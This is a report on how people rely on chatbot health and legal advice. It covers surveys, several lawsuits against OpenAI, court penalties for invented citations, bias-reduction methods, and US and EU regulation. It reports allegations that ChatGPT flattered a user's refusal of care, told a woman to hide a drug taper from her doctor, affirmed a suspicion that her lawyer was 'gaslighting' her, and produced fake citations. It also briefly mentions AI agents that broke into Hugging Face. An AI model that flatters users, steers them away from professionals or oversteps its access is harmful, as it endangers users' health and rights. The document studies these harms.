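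## Who relies on chatbot advice and what happened when it failed

Courts and police keep records on the people they score, but nobody keeps similar records on people who ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor or reopen a lawsuit. Chatbot companies have the conversations but seldom learn what users did next. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of many people, with little detail on each, and from lawsuits that document a few people's experiences in depth.

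### Who asks about health

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. In the United States, Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 and found that 25% had ever used AI for health information or advice. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) equates this to over 66 million people. A few months later, the health research organisation KFF found that 32% of adults had done so in the past year, as reported in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). KFF's figure is higher even though it covers only one year, so either use grew quickly or the surveys' questions and samples differed enough to affect the results.

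Most people use chatbots alongside a doctor. More than half of the recent users in the Gallup survey used them to research a question before or after an appointment. But about 14 million adults, roughly a fifth of all users, reported skipping a visit after using AI. Only 4% of users strongly trusted its accuracy, so people evidently act on advice they don't fully trust. Cost may be one reason. According to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days did not want to pay for a visit, and 14% were unable to.

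Skipping a doctor's visit is often sensible. PBS interviewed an assistant principal named Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. If one in 1,000 of the roughly 14 million people who skipped a visit had a dangerous illness that a doctor would have found, 14,000 people missed a diagnosis, while the rest saved time and money.

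Adults with higher incomes and more education use AI for health more often, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media for health*, but poorer people may depend on it more. KFF found that people with lower incomes were more likely to give cost or poor access to care as a major reason for using it. As a hypothetical example, if 40% of well-off people used a chatbot and a tenth of those users did so instead of seeing a doctor, 4% of well-off people would rely on the chatbot alone. If 30% of poor people used one and a third of those users did so instead of seeing a doctor, the figure would be 10%.

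Uninsured adults also seem more likely to use AI for health. In the KFF survey, 40% of them had done so, compared with 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036, a public policy organisation. However, the survey covered only 1,343 people. If about a tenth were uninsured, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 18 percentage points.

After using AI, 58% of people followed up with a doctor or other professional, but follow-up was less common for mental health. KFF found that Black, Hispanic and uninsured adults were more likely than others to use AI for mental health advice. These groups therefore make more use of AI where follow-up is less common, though this doesn't prove that they check its answers less often than other users with the same problem.

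In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, young adults and Asian Americans were among the most likely to use chatbots for health. 15% said they used them for help deciding whether to see a doctor, and 18% said they wanted information on a subject they were uncomfortable talking about.

Surveys cover people who speak little English least well. Pew's estimates for Asian adults include only English speakers. KFF conducted 75 of its interviews in Spanish, according to SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, so if the result among those respondents were 30%, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. Data on these users would be the most useful, because chatbots perform worse in some languages and often assume the wrong country's law.

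### AI writing in court filings

Court filings give an indirect measure of how many people use AI in legal disputes. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, Kalish (2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of US filings by self-represented litigants. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT's release.

These studies depend on software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and such software makes mistakes. If it flags a share *f* of all filings, wrongly flags a share *a* of those written by people and catches a share *s* of those written by AI, then

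true share of AI filings = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

Suppose a detector flags 18% of filings as AI-written and catches 90% of those that are. The true share of AI-written filings is 19% if the detector wrongly flags 1% of human writing, but 10% if it wrongly flags 10%.

Early detectors were far worse than that for some writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam, and on average the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Newer detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago reported in 2025 that the best of the tools they tested almost never flagged human writing of medium length or longer. But legal filings are full of stock phrases and passages copied from templates, so a detector that works well on essays and reviews may be less accurate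 on them.

The yearly rise is better evidence of AI use than the 18% figure, because a detector that wrongly flagged a fixed share of human writing would have flagged about the same share before ChatGPT existed. Researchers could measure that share by running the detector on filings from before late 2022. They could then repeat the comparison for litigants who speak English as a second language, whom a judge might otherwise wrongly suspect of using AI.

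The percentage counts filings, not people. If 10 of 100 litigants use AI and file ten documents each, while the other 90 file five each, AI accounts for 18% of the filings but only 10% of the litigants. The percentage also doesn't show who used AI for legal advice, since some litigants may only have wanted a translation or better grammar. Some of the worst failures leave no filing. For example, a tenant who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's advice may never submit anything.

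Many of these litigants would have no help without a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

### The pastor with blood clots in his lungs

Scott Winters, the plaintiff who blames ChatGPT for his near death, is a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. He saw several doctors from 2022 onward and says they largely dismissed his symptoms. In June 2024 he began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT recommended consulting a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as he used it more.

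On 4 June 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. Four days later he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Emergency medical staff examined him and said his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor. It explained how to get back to the chair and later suggested that his condition would count as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes.

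On 13 July, Winters called 911, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as not dangerous. Doctors found massive blood clots in both lungs.

Winters's doctors thought the clots had formed because he moved so little. If so, the advice to rest was itself harmful. They also thought a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. In that case, the advice also delayed treatment by up to 39 days. ChatGPT may not have been the only cause of the delay, since the staff who examined him on 8 June did not send him to hospital either.

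Emergency treatment saved Winters's life, but for several weeks he needed help to stand, walk and eat. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he says he also lost his job, career, ministry and home.

He relied on ChatGPT despite his education and the support around him. He has two master's degrees, his wife is a registered nurse, and people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital. When he told ChatGPT this, it allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave" and said that most people did not understand it. His earlier experience with doctors may explain why he relied on it. If doctors dismiss some groups' symptoms more often than others', those groups have more reason to ask a chatbot, and a fault that affects all users equally will harm more of their members.

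Winters sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors judge it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. His case is weak evidence about ChatGPT Health because OpenAI launched it six months after his embolism.

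### The woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine

Bowen Wan, who lived in Seattle, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years. When she learned that she was about to lose her job, she feared that her memory and speech problems would make it hard to find another. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. Her parents allege that it wrote a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and later sped up the reductions. According to the complaint, as reported in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), she went from 400 milligrams a day to none.

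She had seizures as the dose fell. ChatGPT allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. WPXI reports that the New York Times examined logs in which she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually did not. She died on 12 February 2026, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

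The original schedule may have had a more serious fault than its speed. The US label for lamotrigine recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, but a gradual reduction does not protect a person whose epilepsy still needs treatment. A doctor would have had to decide whether she could safely stop at all, and whether she needed another drug first. If the allegations are true, the most serious error was treating new seizures as a sign of progress, because they were the clearest warning that she still needed the drug.

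Her parents will have to show that the reduction contributed to her death, a question no court has yet considered. The timing makes a connection plausible but can't prove it. About one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die suddenly each year, including some who take their medicine, and the risk is higher for people with frequent convulsive seizures.

Wan also used ChatGPT far more than most people, sending it more than 1,500 messages a week on average in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She had moved to the United States from a village in China and kept in touch with her parents by phone, so they could not easily see how she was. Her parents sued in a California state court on 27 October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively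 practising medicine without a licence.

### Other medical lawsuits and OpenAI's answers

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleges that he was in hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. He says that it helped him choose medicines, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, published in October 2026. Cause and effect are especially hard to separate in this case because bad advice about medicines can make a person ill, but a person who is already becoming ill may also turn to a chatbot more often and stop listening to a doctor.

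An earlier suit concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents allege he had followed ChatGPT's medical advice, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking. It said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available and that it had since improved responses in sensitive and acute situations.

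This answer is relevant to how safe ChatGPT is now, but not to whether the earlier version was safe enough to release. Lawsuits are about older models because people need time to recover, find a lawyer and prepare a complaint. Winters sued a year after his embolism.

OpenAI answered Winters by saying that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, advice that is easiest to follow for people who can get that care. Winters, Wan and Rosenthal apparently could, since each had been in contact with doctors. They allege instead that ChatGPT encouraged them to disregard people who might have corrected it.

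Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and the Nelson family. Lawyers tend to choose cases with severe harm, a sympathetic plaintiff and a long written record. The similarities between the suits therefore reflect both which cases lawyers accept and how ChatGPT behaved.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In the best-known legal case, the plaintiff is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, whose opponent, Graciela Dela Torre, took a chatbot's advice. Kalish summarises the company's account. In January 2024, Dela Torre settled a claim for long-term disability benefits and signed a release giving up the right to pursue it further. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he reminded her that the release ruled this out.

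Dela Torre then allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT's answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she eventually produced two lawsuits, more than 60 filings and a subpoena with ChatGPT. These documents included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of the company's own lawyers.

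The wording of her question may have mattered. A question about gaslighting calls for a judgment of the lawyer's character, which the letters alone could hardly support. She could instead have asked a legal question, such as "Is my lawyer right that the release prevents me from reopening the case?" Escher and colleagues found something similar when chatbots accepted homeowners' view that they needed to stop a forced sale. Giving a model the same letters with each question would be an easy way to test whether the wording matters.

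Dela Torre had given up her right to the disability claim a year earlier, so ChatGPT did not cause that loss. According to Nippon, ChatGPT led her to lose the lawyers who had advised her correctly and to spend months on a case she was unlikely to win. Nippon also had to pay lawyers to answer her filings, so a chatbot's bad legal advice can harm people who never used it.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice", but argues that it lacks the knowledge and intent needed to be liable for her actions. Kalish considers these positions contradictory. They aren't strictly contradictory, since a tool can be useful without having intent. But if a company promotes its product as a substitute for legal help that people can't afford, it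 should expect them to follow the product's advice.

Nippon replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, because the company trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. It also cites OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which the company called the agents "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI argues that persistence does not show that an AI system wanted a result. On 9 October 2026, the case was still pending in a federal court in Illinois, where the parties were disputing OpenAI's request to dismiss it, among other matters.

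### Penalties for invented citations

Courts have penalised even people who did not know that their citations were invented. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, decided in February 2024, Jonathan Karlen represented himself before the Missouri Court of Appeals in a dispute over unpaid wages. Only 2 of the 24 cases he cited were real. He apologised and said he had hired an online consultant to write the brief for less than 1% of what a lawyer would have cost, without knowing that the consultant would use AI. The court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal fees.

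Other courts have been more lenient. In 2023, Felicity Harber appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265 and cited nine decisions that AI had invented. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were fake and did not punish her for citing them. The citations wasted the tribunal's time and may have given her false hope. She lost the appeal, but the tribunal said they had made no difference to the outcome.

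Lawyers have also relied on cases that ChatGPT invented, and in June 2023 a New York judge fined two of them and their firm $5,000 for it in *Mata v. Avianca*. A lawyer's client can complain about the lawyer and perhaps sue, but Karlen had to bear the fees and the lost appeal himself.

By November 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions worldwide about material that AI had invented. Self-represented litigants were responsible for over half. The database doesn't count each group's filings that used AI without false material, so it can't show whether self-represented litigants make the mistake more often than lawyers. Judges may also describe a lawyer's false citation in a written decision but give a self-represented litigant only a brief warning.

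### How poverty, distance and the lack of a lawyer make errors worse

Bad advice does more damage the longer it takes to discover, and people who live far from a hospital have less time to discover it. Doctors can normally give a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke only within four and a half hours of the first symptoms. If two people have a stroke and each waits three hours because a chatbot said to rest, the one who lives 15 minutes from a hospital arrives with more than an hour left for a scan and treatment. The one who lives two hours away arrives half an hour too late for the drug.

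OpenAI reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT received nearly 600,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a hospital. It also said about 70% of health conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. People far from a hospital may benefit most from good advice, since it could persuade them to set out early, but they also have the least time to recover if the advice is wrong.

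Poverty delays the discovery of an error in another way. Someone who can pay for an appointment may still see a doctor after a chatbot wrongly reassures them, and the doctor can correct the mistake. Someone who used the chatbot to avoid the fee may wait until the symptoms become unbearable. In the United States, people who lose their jobs can also lose their health insurance, which may leave them more dependent on free advice and less able to pay a doctor to check it.

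In a legal dispute, the deadline may pass before anyone notices a chatbot's error. A tenant in Los Angeles has ten court days to respond to an eviction lawsuit. If a chatbot gives her the wrong deadline and the first free legal aid appointment is three weeks away, the adviser may have to ask the court to reopen the case. The landlord's lawyer will notice the missed deadline but has no duty to warn her. On average, 83% of landlords and 4% of tenants have a lawyer in US eviction cases, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel.

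Dela Torre's case shows that access to a lawyer isn't enough if a chatbot persuades the client that the lawyer is wrong. Winters and Wan allege something similar about family and doctors. This risk depends on whether users still listen to people who disagree with the chatbot, which measures of poverty, distance and insurance would not capture.

### People whom chatbots helped

Chatbot advice has also reportedly helped some patients. In 2023, the US television programme *Today* reported on a mother who had taken her son to 17 doctors over three years because of chronic pain. She entered his symptoms and the details of his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis. The family was persistent, had access to many doctors, and used the answer to get an appointment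 with the right specialist rather than to avoid seeing one.

In October 2025, NBC News reported that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had fallen behind on rent and could not afford a lawyer. She used ChatGPT and Perplexity to find possible errors in the court's decisions and prepare an appeal. She overturned her eviction and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. Her success does not prove that all the chatbots' advice was good, just as a death after chatbot advice does not prove that the advice caused it. But she had much more to lose by doing nothing than Dela Torre did.

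Neither the recovery stories nor the lawsuits show how often chatbot advice helps or harms people. Reporters look for dramatic recoveries and lawyers look for serious injuries. Neither looks for someone like Wilson, who saves an afternoon by not seeing a doctor about a minor ailment. The lawsuits also have no comparison group, so they can't show that chatbots fail poor people, women or migrants more often than others. None of the plaintiffs mainly claims that ChatGPT treated them worse because of who they were.

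To find out whether bad advice harms some groups more than others, researchers would have to follow users from different groups and record what happened to them. Suppose bad advice seriously harms 1 in 10,000 users in one group and 2 in 10,000 in another. A study would need about 235,000 users from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A survey of 5,500 people is far too small, but enough people use ChatGPT in a week for such a study.

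## Remedies in models, interfaces and law

Developers and lawmakers are already acting without a study of that size. Developers try to remove bias from a model's answers or catch errors before anyone acts on them. Lawmakers decide who must test a system and who pays when its advice does harm. Some of these remedies can make groups more equal without helping anyone, and several of the best-known laws do not address bias.

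### Hiding who the patient is

The simplest technical remedy is to delete a patient's sex, age and race before the model processes the case, but other parts of the record can introduce the same bias. The care management tool favoured White patients even though it never received anyone's race.

Hiding sex and age can also harm patients directly. Doctors estimate kidney function from blood creatinine with a formula that includes both. Suppose a 30-year-old man and an 80-year-old woman each have a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre. The 2021 formula, which leaves out race, estimates the man's kidney function at 83 and the woman's at 46, low enough for doctors to reduce the dose of some drugs. Software without this information would have to treat the two patients alike, and a dose that suits the man could build up in the woman's blood. EQUITRIAGE found that hiding identity also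 made triage ratings less accurate.

A hospital could instead hide only details that should never matter, such as the patient's name. Someone would have to decide what to hide for each task.

### Fine-tuning against biased answers

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on chosen examples. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) fine-tuned four small open models, two of them built for medicine. Google's Gemini first answered about 1,500 medical questions that did not mention the patient's identity. The researchers then added a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to each question, and the model being trained answered the new version twice. Software measured which answer was closer in meaning to Gemini's, and training made that answer more likely and the other less likely.

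For each pair of answers, the training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(*a* − *b* − *γ*).

Here *a* and *b* measure the probability the model assigns to the closer and the more distant answer, adjusted for length. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *γ* is a margin. The loss is 0.69 when *a* exceeds *b* by exactly the margin, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. The model therefore learns most from pairs it does not yet separate clearly.

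Before the training, changing only a patient's race and gender shifted the probability that OpenBioLLM, one of the medical models, would recommend a scan by more than 15 percentage points in six of ten cases, and by 35 in one case. After the training, the race and gender gaps in scans and referrals shrank for all four models. Differences in triage ratings were no longer larger than chance could explain. Accuracy on 500 questions about biomedical research did not fall noticeably.

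The method teaches a model to answer as if the patient had no identity. If the teacher model's answers are suited to a man with typical symptoms, the model will learn to give women advice meant for men. Poulain and colleagues therefore warn that someone must check for questions where different answers are justified, such as those about pregnancy. The method worked nearly as well when each model acted as its own teacher, which suggests that much of the gain came from consistency rather than better medical judgment.

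The best results came from combining fine-tuning with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain et al., 2024), an earlier study of eight models, also found that such prompts could reduce bias. In EQUITRIAGE, however, these prompts made most models less consistent, so a hospital would have to test them on its own model and task.

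Newer methods change other parts of training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) changes the reward model, which scores answers during training and can learn prejudices from the people whose ratings it is trained on. This reduced bias in three language models' answers on a general, non-medical test of stereotypes. Many such methods need people to label examples by group, which is expensive. *C2PO* (2025) is designed to avoid this labeling by finding the misleading cues automatically.

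### Levelling down

A remedy levels down when it makes groups equal by serving one of them worse. Suppose a triage system catches 95% of emergencies in men and 85% in women. A developer could close the gap by ignoring about one in ten of the correct alarms about men.

| | Missed in men | Missed in women | Gap in detection | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 50 | 150 | 10 points | 200 |
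| After levelling down | 150 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| After improving detection in women | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

A test that measures only the gap between groups can give two systems the same score even when one misses three times as many emergencies as the other. When a program adjusts a model to minimise that gap and nobody checks how, it may do so by discarding alarms for real emergencies. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many standard fairness methods reduce gaps by making performance worse in this way. They proposed setting a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

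The main measure in Poulain and colleagues' fine-tuning study was the largest difference between any two groups, which can shrink when the best-treated group is treated worse. They tested general accuracy on other questions, so their results do not show whether the patients who had been worse off received better answers.

When care is scarce, as with donated kidneys, helping one group may require giving less to another. In triage, however, missing emergencies among men does not help women.

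### Separate cutoffs for each group

A hospital can also keep the same model and change the score at which it acts. In the earlier example, a model estimates women's risk at half its true value. If the hospital sends men to the emergency department at a score of 1% and women at 0.5%, both go at a true risk of 1%. This helps the women without making the men worse off.

This works only if the hospital knows the size of the error, which is hard to measure for small groups. If it has records of 20 emergencies in a minority and sets a cutoff that catches 18 of them, the same cutoff might catch anywhere from about 68% to 97% of future emergencies in that group. The error may also vary within a group, as it did in EQUITRIAGE, where Gemini underrated older women but not younger ones.

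Separate cutoffs may also be illegal. US law forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race on hiring tests. Courts have been more willing to accept differences by sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores that took account of gender, because this made the predictions more accurate. Broward County's failure to use the separate version for women shows the drawback of not distinguishing by sex.

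### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A system can handle clear cases itself and pass doubtful ones to a nurse or a lawyer. Suppose a nurse reviews every patient whose estimated risk is between 0.8% and 1.2%. If the model estimates women's risk at half its true value, a man with a true risk of 1% reaches the nurse, but a woman with the same risk scores 0.5% and stays at home. Review catches errors in scores near the cutoff but misses wrong scores far from it, which bias can produce. Erik Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that withholding a model's least certain predictions could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups.

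A better way to choose cases for review would be for the hospital to run each case twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and send it to a nurse if the ratings differed. With DeepSeek's flip rate of 12.0%, the nurse would see about one case in eight. The nurse could then decide whether sex mattered medically, so the hospital would not have to hide the patient's sex from the software. But this would miss bias that affects both versions, such as bias from stigmatising words in the notes. It also depends on the nurse being willing to overrule the software, and Spanish police officers rarely overruled theirs.

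A consumer chatbot has no nurse to question the user, but its interface can ask for missing facts. Symptom checkers do this, and in one experiment a good symptom checker improved people's decisions while a chatbot did not. For a legal question, the chatbot could withhold a deadline until the user says where the case is and when the papers arrived. Such questions should help inexperienced users most.

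### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients, helps judges interpret facts and apply the law, or helps police estimate whether someone will become a victim of crime. AI in medical devices is also high-risk if the device needs outside certification.

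Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose, which removes a common excuse for not checking. Where appropriate, the system's instructions must report how well it works for particular groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to overrule it and must know about automation bias.

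None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for triage, court and police systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for triage, court and police systems and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

Even then, the Act will classify systems mainly by what their developers intend them for, so a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or triage may escape the high-risk duties, although people use it to decide whether to call an ambulance. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules people wrote. A score sheet like Kentucky's, with a fixed number of points for each answer, might therefore fall outside it and still be biased.

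### US rules for hospitals and medical software

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies it to patient care decision support tools, a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

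The duty to search would have caught the race adjustment in kidney formulas, but probably not the care management tool, which did not use race. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but someone has to discover the problem first. The rule applies to hospitals that use the software, not to companies whose chatbots advise the public directly.

Two later changes weakened the rule. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that unintentionally harm one group more than another, as most biased software does. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's protection against discrimination based on gender identity but left in place the duties about race, age and other forms of sex discrimination.

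In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on which decision support software for professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

The FDA does not review exempt software before sale, so developers do not have to show the agency that it works equally well for every group. The guidance recommends describing the data behind the advice, which could help a doctor notice that the data included few patients like the one being treated. The exemption relies on professionals to use this information to catch errors, but clinicians in experiments often followed biased advice even when it came with an explanation.

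### State bans on AI therapy

US states have restricted AI more in mental health than in any other field. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states with laws on the subject, omitting Colorado and Maine but adding Utah. Moen's list includes only laws that Moen could read in official sources.

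The laws also differ in what they allow. Illinois forbids offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It also forbids clinicians to let AI make therapeutic decisions. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist or doctor, and from offering one programmed to provide mental health care. Tennessee's law forbids only advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah permits mental health chatbots if they tell users that they are not human. California's governor vetoed a bill that, according to *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026), would have let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy.

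State bans on AI therapy may not reach the chatbots that most people use. Many of the bans do not cover general products such as ChatGPT, whose makers do not market them as therapy, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans. A user in Illinois who loses access to such an app can still describe the same problem to a general chatbot, which may handle it better or worse than the app did.

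### What New York's S7263 would have done

The therapy bans largely rest on the states' power to license professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Licensing laws bar people from practising medicine or law without a licence. They are hard to apply to chatbots because a chatbot is not a person and its maker can argue that it only provides information. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI raises the question of whether they apply to legal work done by a chatbot.

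In May 2026 Pennsylvania used its existing medical licensing law to sue Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. The state asked a court to stop what it called the unlawful practice of medicine (Pennsylvania Department of State, *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). The law does not require the state to show that anyone was injured. The following month, bots on five other sites gave a reporter false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers, according to White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026). The reporter had chosen or created doctor characters and asked for the numbers, so the test does not show how often ordinary users see them.

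New York's Senate Bill S7263 tried to solve the problem with a test of whether a chatbot's conduct would break licensing law if a person did the same. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in April 2025, and senators narrowed it greatly in May 2026. The table compares the original version, as Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* describes it, with the later version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025).

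| | Original bill | Bill after May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it would forbid | Letting a chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who could sue | Any person, for actual damages | The state attorney general |
| Further penalty | Legal fees if the violation was wilful | Up to $15,000 a day |
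| Would a notice that the user is talking to AI prevent liability? | No | No |
| Exception if a user deliberately bypasses safeguards | No | Yes |

Both versions required operators to tell users clearly that they were talking to AI, but doing so did not shield operators from liability. Such a notice does not correct wrong advice. Scott Winters knew that ChatGPT was not a doctor but allegedly stayed in his recliner anyway. Under the later version, a disclaimer elsewhere on the page could not cancel a bot's claim to be a doctor.

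A New Yorker with Winters's experience might have been able to sue under the original bill, but there would probably have been no violation under the narrower version, because his main complaint is that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice, not that it claimed to have a medical licence.

Gonzalez wrote in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (March 2026) that people could still ask a chatbot for general information and advice as long as it did not present itself as a licensed professional, but the bill at that time contained no such condition. The New York State Bar Association's committee on AI backed the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) but objected that it treated interior design and medicine alike. The committee wanted to start with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk.

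S7263 never became law. The Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the legislature adjourned, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263*. Because 2026 was the second year of a two-year cycle, bills that had not passed both houses died and would need new numbers if reintroduced, according to NYSAFP's *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026). Legislators did pass another bill by Gonzalez, which would, among other things, stop chatbots from engaging minors in unsupervised therapy, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed limits on companion chatbots on 28 October, effective 1 January, but these apply to under-18s and do not help adults who ask for medical or legal advice.

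A member of the House introduced a bill in March 2026 against chatbots that impersonate medical, legal or financial professionals, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Stop AI Chatbots from Impersonating Doctors, Lawyers* (2026). There was still no federal statute in late October, according to Moen.

### What the companies require

AI companies set their own rules for medical and legal uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its products for tailored medical or legal advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, businesses that use its models to give consumers medical or legal advice must have a qualified professional review the advice before consumers receive it, and must disclose that they used AI. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids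 automated decisions without human supervision in health care, law and similar fields when those decisions seriously harm a person's rights. Google also tells users in its general terms not to rely on its services for medical or legal advice.

These policies govern what customers do and have little effect on a person who asks about their own illness. They may protect the companies in court better than they protect users. When news reports in late 2025 said that ChatGPT would stop giving medical and legal advice, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Escher and colleagues classified more than half of chatbots' answers to people with legal problems as legal advice.

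### Which rules address bias

Of these rules, only the AI Act and section 1557 require anyone to look for unequal treatment of groups. The FDA's exemption and the companies' review requirements rely on professionals to catch wrong advice, regardless of who receives it. The therapy bans and S7263 concern who may act as a professional. A chatbot that never claimed to have a licence but told women more often than men to stay at home would comply with the final version of S7263.

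Rules about accuracy can still narrow or widen a gap between groups. Suppose a chatbot misses 10% of emergencies described in English and 20% of those described in Somali. If professional review halves both rates, the gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5. But if the reviewers speak only English and catch none of the missed emergencies in Somali, only the English rate halves, and the gap grows to 15 points. A regulator would have to ask for the results in each language to see the difference.

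### Liability or access

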